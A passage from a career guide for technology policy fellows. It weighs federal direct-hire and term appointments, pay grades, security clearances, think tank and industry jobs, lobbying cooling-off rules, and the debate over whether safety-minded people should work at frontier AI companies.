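Direct hire is probably the best route for a technical fellow whom an agency already knows. The agency does not rank applicants or apply veterans' preference, so it can pick anyone who is qualified. In 2024 OPM authorised direct hiring of IT specialists, computer scientists and engineers working on AI, and of management and program analysts at middle grades. Government Executive (2024) reported that the authority would run through 2028 unless OPM ended it sooner. The analyst jobs matter because many fellows want to work on policy rather than write software.

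Direct hire is a way of filling jobs, and those jobs aren't always permanent. In one undated vacancy notice, NIST used direct hire for a specialist in biological AI models, whose appointment it could extend for up to four years without further competition. The job might also have a one-year trial period, after which the employee would lose it unless the agency certified in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". The agency can consider its own needs as well as the person's performance, so good work may not be enough to keep the job.

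Excepted-service jobs fall outside the normal competitive hiring rules. Agencies use one category, Schedule A, for jobs where ordinary competition is impractical, and OPM offered it for AI hiring in 2024 alongside direct hire. Term appointments, in either the competitive or the excepted service, have a fixed end date. The Presidential Innovation Fellows programme also offers fixed-term jobs, placing technologists in agencies for a year. GSA, which runs the programme, says the 2026 class went to ten agencies, including the State Department and NIST. Unlike IPA detailees, these fellows are federal employees with federal benefits. But someone who has just finished one fellowship may not want another that leaves them looking for a job again a year later.

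Political appointees need the administration's backing, and the hiring order exempts them. Most junior appointees have traditionally come in under Schedule C, which covers confidential or policy-supporting roles. Trump added Schedule G in July 2025 for other policy jobs. Newhouse (2026), in *Trump quietly hired political appointees under a new job classification*, reported that the administration was using it before any regulation had established it. OPM replied that an executive order had created the category and that the agency had issued guidance. For fellows who support the administration, an appointment may be the quickest way into an influential job. But it also identifies them with one party, which could make it harder to get a career job or a job with the other party later.

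### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests advanced AI models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which it now calls CAISSI. The center has offices in Washington and San Francisco, works with AI companies before they release their most capable models, and has had access to direct hire, a faster way to fill federal jobs. All six of its teams were "not hiring at this time" when NIST updated *Careers at CAISSI* on 30 September 2026, so fellows may have to look elsewhere even though the center seems an obvious employer for them.

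There may be other ways to work there. NIST had earlier invited experts as guest researchers as well as employees, according to *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, and one team takes research associates through the National Academies in February and August. These are not permanent jobs, but they could keep a fellow close to the work until one opens. It is also unclear who will set the centre's future hiring priorities. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months and NIST's director took over temporarily, Morris reported in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*.

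### Where Horizon's alumni have gone

Horizon's main examples of alumni employers are the Departments of State and War and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. Its 2025 announcement also listed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Neither announcement gives the alumni's names, job titles or types of appointment, so it is unclear how many of these jobs were permanent.

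Jobs at the biotechnology commission were not permanent, because Congress created it to write a report, which it delivered in April 2025, and then close. A job there could still be excellent for a biologist's career, since the commission worked closely with Congress and defence officials, but the biologist would soon need a new one. The State and War departments are permanent, although either can hire people for fixed terms.

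Trump's hiring order does not cover GAO, which audits the government for Congress and is not part of the executive branch. For a fellow who likes investigating how agencies use technology, GAO could offer much of the stability people traditionally expected from the civil service.

Horizon's examples may also be out of date. In July 2025 it named the same three main employers as in its 2027 announcement, except that it used the Department of War's older name. The examples therefore don't show whether any alumni have joined an agency since July 2025. They would be much more useful if Horizon published the year of each hire and whether the person still works there.

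### Pay and security clearances

Most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule, which runs from GS-1 to GS-15. Federal News Network reports that most Tech Force recruits enter at GS-13 or GS-14, with salaries of about $130,000 to $195,000. On the ordinary 2026 scale for Washington, GS-13 starts at about $122,000 and GS-14 at about $144,000. Someone with only a few years' experience might enter at GS-12, which starts at about $102,000.

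A Horizon fellow earning $130,000 would therefore take a modest pay cut to start at GS-13 but get a raise at GS-14. Both grades pay far more than the estimated $68,000 or so for a House legislative assistant.

Federal pay compares even less well with that of Horizon's newer AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places experienced people in executive branch offices to work on AI security. According to Ogar's *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (2026), fellows earn $170,000 to $200,000 or more and senior fellows earn at least $250,000. General Schedule salaries stop at about $197,000. The high pay may be necessary to recruit such people quickly, but it is in tension with Zwetsloot's earlier aim of not attracting fellows who would refuse a government salary afterwards.

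Some agency jobs also require a security clearance, which gives a person access to classified information. People cannot apply for a clearance on their own, so an agency or contractor has to sponsor them. A clearance is different from the "public trust" background check that all Presidential Innovation Fellows must pass. Fellows placed in the White House, the Department of Defense or the White House budget office often need something higher than that check, according to Presidential Innovation Fellows' *Common questions*.

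A secret clearance usually takes a few months, while a top-secret one can take most of a year or longer. Foreign contacts, debts and past drug use can slow the investigation. Waiting for a clearance could take up much of a one-year fellowship, although agencies sometimes grant interim access. But once granted, the clearance makes the fellow more valuable to the next employer. Horizon says that prior clearance "significantly accelerates onboarding" for its rapid response fellows, and it should do the same for a permanent job. Given two similar placements, a fellow who wants to work in national security should usually prefer the one that comes with a clearance.

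### Choosing between an agency and Congress

80,000 Hours' case for aiming at the executive branch in the long run still holds for senior jobs, and agency jobs also pay more than most junior jobs in Congress. But the advice predates the hiring freeze and the mass dismissals, and agency jobs now look less secure for people starting their careers, as former fellows would be.

The *Federal Government Hiring Playbook* from the Tech Talent Project divides federal jobs into temporary "tours of duty" and career civil service. Fellows would do well to plan for a tour even if they hope for a career, by keeping up their technical skills and outside contacts and saving enough to live on if they are suddenly dismissed.

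Trump's appointees will control agency hiring until January 2029, while Democrats will be hiring for congressional committees from January 2027. A fellow who has worked for Democrats will probably find it easier to get a job in Congress for the next two years, and one with Republican connections may do better in an agency. The choice is harder for fellows who want to avoid party politics, because even career vacancies now need approval from an agency's leadership.

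For a fellow with two offers, the details of each job matter more than general advice. A permanent agency job that already has approval and funding is probably better than a job with a representative who is about to retire. A two-year agency term is much closer in security to an ordinary House job, so a fellow choosing between those should decide mainly on the work and the supervisor.

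## Leaving for a think tank, industry or research

Think tanks and companies do not need a hiring authority to take on a former fellow, so leaving government is often quicker than staying. TechCongress estimates that about two-thirds of its fellows leave, roughly half of them for civil society and half for industry.

### Think tanks

A think tank researcher studies policy questions, publishes the results and tries to get officials and congressional staff to use them. The main attraction for a former fellow is having more time for each question. A legislative assistant may have an afternoon to work out whether a bill's definition of an AI model makes sense, whereas a researcher can spend months on it and publish the answer under their own name. But the legislative assistant can get the definition changed before the bill comes out, while the researcher has to persuade the assistant to do it.

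Most think tanks depend on grants from foundations, and some also take money from companies or governments. A grant often covers one project for a year or two, so a researcher's job can end when the grant does. Before accepting an offer, a fellow should ask how the job is funded and when that funding ends.

Horizon fellows who spend their fellowship at a think tank have the simplest route to a think tank job, because the host can offer them one. But the host then has to find the money for their salary, as a congressional office would. A junior fellow has only six months, and raising a new grant can take longer, so it makes sense to ask about funding in the first few weeks. Horizon's announcements do not name any fellows whose hosts kept them on.

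Funding can also limit what a researcher feels free to write. In *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, Douglas (2026) describes Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) as by far the largest funder in AI safety and says it has never directly funded campaigns to pause AI development. Douglas also says that junior safety researchers tend to be cautious about criticising AI companies. These are one observer's impressions, but a fellow who wants to argue for an unpopular policy has reason to check who funds a think tank as well as what it has published.

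B Cavello, a 2021 TechCongress fellow, advised Senator Wyden on privacy, internet governance and algorithmic accountability. Cavello is now Director of Emerging Technologies at Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, and has written there about publicly oriented AI and about AI in international development. According to Aspen Digital's *B Cavello*, they had previously worked for IBM and led research on fairness and AI's effect on workers at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. Cavello had worked in nonprofit AI policy before going to Congress, so they did not need the fellowship to enter the field, though it may have taught them how Congress works.

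Anna Lenhart has moved in and out of government more than once. She led an AI ethics initiative in IBM's federal consulting division before becoming a 2020 TechCongress fellow. In a podcast interview that TechCongress reposted, she said she had expected to work on automated decision systems and data rights. She instead joined the House Judiciary Committee's investigation of competition in digital markets, after realising that companies were using automated systems for much of the conduct being investigated. Competition has remained one of her research subjects.

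After the fellowship, Lenhart became the senior technology aide to Representative Lori Trahan, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anna Lenhart*. She then left Congress for a policy fellowship at George Washington University and later returned to government as a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to re:publica's *Anna Lenhart*. She has since left government again and is a doctoral candidate at the University of Maryland. The Knight institute calls her an independent scholar, although Tech Policy Press' *Anna Lenhart* still lists the George Washington fellowship.

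While at George Washington, Lenhart was also a nonresident scholar at the Carnegie Endowment and a researcher in a University of Maryland lab, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Anna Lenhart*. Nonresident posts usually offer a title and a place to publish rather than a full-time salary, so an alumnus with three affiliations does not necessarily have three incomes, or a good income from any of them.

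Leaving has let Lenhart publish criticism that a staffer could not. In *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*, Lenhart (2026) criticised Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker of the House, for setting out his priorities without a plan to rebuild Congress's staff. Committees employ just over half as many people as at their peak in the early 1990s, and she argued that lobbyists heavily influence or write many bills as a result. A Democratic staffer would be very unlikely to publish this about the party's leader two weeks after an election.

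### Company jobs and technical work

The policy-oriented roles that TechCongress alumni take in industry can vary widely. One former fellow might lobby officials for a company, while another works out how a proposed law would affect its products. TechCongress' description suggests that few alumni return to ordinary engineering or research, where they would use their fellowship experience much less.

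Julie Lin, a 2022 TechCongress fellow, considered returning to industry. She had been a hardware engineer at Microsoft, working on laptops, phones and the HoloLens headset. In TechCongress' *Alumni Spotlight*, Lin said that after the fellowship she missed building a product from start to finish. It also bothered her that policy work had few numbers to show whether she was having any effect. At the time of the interview, she was an independent consultant on technology policy. She had worked with nonprofits and foundations, and was building a tool with someone else from TechCongress to map what influences policy.

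Lin is hard to place in any one of TechCongress' three groups because she works for herself, advises nonprofits and is developing a product. Her arrangement would suit other engineers who like both advising and product development, if they can find clients and live with an irregular income.

Lin also said that technologists struggle to explain the value of their skills in policy, and that policy people have the same trouble in technology. This could hurt fellows who apply for technical jobs. TechCongress warns applicants that they will not deliver any products during the fellowship, and a hiring manager may see only a year without engineering.

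The evidence on how much a year away harms a technical career is anecdotal, and the answer probably depends on the field. A hardware engineer's skills should survive a year in Congress fairly well. Machine learning changes faster. Vitalik Buterin wrote in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that AI had gone from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. A fellow who hopes to return to AI research should try to keep a technical project going, although congressional hours make this difficult. TechCongress gives each fellow up to $2,000 for conferences, courses and certifications, which would help a little.

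Companies usually pay more than think tanks or the government, and the leading AI companies also offer shares, which can be worth more than the salary. If the company is private, fellows need to ask when employees can sell their shares. Fellows can often check the pay before applying, because California, New York and Washington, DC, require most employers to state a salary range in job advertisements. American nonprofits also list the pay of their highest earners in their tax returns.

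### Limits on lobbying and job hunting

A former staffer who joins a company may have to wait before lobbying old colleagues. A criminal law, 18 U.S.C. § 207, sets most of these cooling-off periods, and the Senate adds its own rule.

| Former job | Whom they may not lobby | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| House personal office, above the pay threshold | The member they worked for and that member's staff | One year |
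| House committee, above the pay threshold | The committee's members and staff, and anyone who was a member in the staffer's last year | One year |
| Senate office or committee, above the pay threshold | The whole Senate | One year |
| Senate office or committee, below the threshold, if they become a registered lobbyist | Their former office or committee | One year |
| Federal agency, any level | The federal government, on specific cases, contracts or agreements they worked on | Permanently |
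| Federal agency, senior official | Their former agency, on any subject | One year |

A staffer meets the congressional threshold by earning at least three-quarters of a member's salary for at least 60 days in their last year. Members earn $174,000, so the threshold is $130,500. Average inflation-adjusted pay is below that for House legislative assistants and legislative directors, and just below it for professional staff on House committees. A typical Senate legislative director earns well above it.

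Suppose a legislative director earning $140,000 in a representative's office leaves to join an AI company. For a year, the director may not contact the representative or anyone in that office to ask for official action on the company's behalf, such as support for an amendment. The director also may not help a foreign government influence US officials.

But the director may lobby every other House office, the Senate and federal agencies from the first day. They may also tell colleagues at the company how the representative thinks and whom to approach, as long as the colleagues make the contact themselves. They may have lunch with friends from the old office if nobody lobbies there. This restriction is mild for a company that wants someone who understands Congress in general. It would matter much more if the director had left a senator's office, because they could not lobby anyone in the Senate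 for a year.

Fellows paid by a nonprofit are probably not subject to the congressional cooling-off period, because the law applies to employees of Congress and depends on their rate of pay. Even if the fellowship salary counted, a Horizon fellow on $130,000 would be just below the $130,500 threshold. A senior fellow on $190,000 would be above it, and should get written advice from the House or Senate ethics committee before lobbying.

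Fellows in agencies face more restrictions after they leave. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act treats people on detail as agency employees for the purposes of section 207. A fellow who helped negotiate an agreement for the government to test a company's models could therefore never represent that company, or anyone else, before the government on that agreement. They could still lobby on AI bills or general regulations, which do not involve specific parties.

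House staff above the pay threshold must tell the House Ethics Committee within three business days of starting to negotiate for a private job, and must stay out of matters where the job creates a conflict. Agency employees have to step back earlier, as they generally cannot work on matters that would directly affect a company's finances once they have sent it a CV. This also applies to fellows on detail.

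TechCongress requires its fellows to follow House and Senate ethics rules and to sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest, including through the finances of a partner or dependants. These rules do little about a fellow who hopes to work for an AI company one day, who has nothing to declare but may be reluctant to annoy a potential employer. Douglas has heard of people applying to AI safety fellowships mainly as a fast track into an AI company. Horizon and TechCongress are policy programmes, but some of their fellows may have the same aim.

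### The dispute over joining an AI company

Some fellows enter policy because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. For them, whether to take a job at a company developing it is a moral question as well as a practical one.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, urged safety-minded employees to resign. He addressed the letter to researchers he had trained or whose training drew on his work. He accepted that they have far more information and resources inside the companies than they would outside, but argued that their safety work is not slowing the AI race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. He also rejected the companies' claims that they must build the technology before China or a less moral competitor does.

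Part of Bengio's argument is about self-deception. He wrote that for years he told himself the dangers were remote and others would fix them in time, because this let him continue the work he loved. Employees with large salaries have even more reason to believe they are doing good where they are. Bengio has an interest of his own, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit developing safer AI, and is looking for staff. But this also means that some of the people who take his advice could work there. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work.

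The blogger Scott Alexander made the best recent case for working inside AI companies in his essay *Against SURA*. SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", is his name for the view that safety-minded companies should stop work and their employees should quit, whatever everyone else does. According to the summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander argues that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen. Without one, he argues, a good outcome depends on the leading companies taking alignment (making sure AI systems pursue the goals people intend) seriously, and persuading everyone who cares about alignment to leave would make that less likely.

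Alexander has since said that if governments fail to agree, his second choice is for the most safety-minded companies to arrange a pause among themselves (reply quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). They would presumably reach such an agreement more easily if people who wanted it still worked there.

Mowshowitz agrees that a pause may well fail and calls this Alexander's strongest point, but he thinks that employees who resign and explain why do a lot to alert the public. He adds that reasonable versions of this strategy would probably help even without a pause. Vitalik Buterin objects to Alexander's fallback plan, in which the more careful companies race ahead to gain time for safety work. He says it is in practice the same as an openly nationalistic plan, since both assume that the good side should build dangerous AI first.

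People with similar worries have moved both into and out of AI companies. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). The following year, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. He argued that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety (Benton, 2026, *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*).

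This debate is mostly about researchers, but a former fellow is more likely to join a company's policy team. Such a person might not make the models more capable, but could help the company weaken a bill that would make them safer. Alexander's argument only works for a policy employee who can change what the company lobbies for. A junior hire usually can't, so the argument is stronger for a senior hire with a say in the company's positions. For most other fellows who share Bengio's fears, a think tank or an evaluator such as METR looks like the better choice.

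### Returning to government

In its career guide for emerging technology policy, Horizon encourages people to test their fit for the work and notes that they often move between institutions. A fellow who leaves need not treat the decision as final. Lenhart returned to government, as did Victoria Houed, the 2020 fellow who went to Schmidt Futures and later the Commerce Department. But two examples don't show how easy it is to return, and anyone who tried and failed is unlikely to appear in an alumni profile.

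Returning to government is probably easier from a think tank. Researchers there keep meeting officials and writing about policy, so they remain visible to congressional offices that hire people they know. But their publications can count against them, because a political employer may search for anything embarrassing. A fellow who wants to work for either party later should be careful with jokes about politicians.

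People returning to government from a company often take a large pay cut and may have to sell their shares. Agency employees generally cannot work on matters that would affect a company if they own more than a small amount of its stock, so an AI specialist with shares in an AI company might be unable to do an AI office's work until they sold them. The government can let them postpone the capital gains tax, but shares in a private company may be hard to sell. New agency employees must also normally stay out of matters involving their former employer for a year, unless the agency gives them permission.

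Returning to government gets harder with time. A security clearance is usually much easier to restore within about two years of leaving the job that required it. Turnover in Congress is high, so a fellow who comes back after five years may find that almost everyone they worked with has left. Other alumni can partly make up for the lost contacts. For example, Maurice Turner, a 2017 fellow, was on the alumni panel at TechCongress' orientation for its 2026 class.
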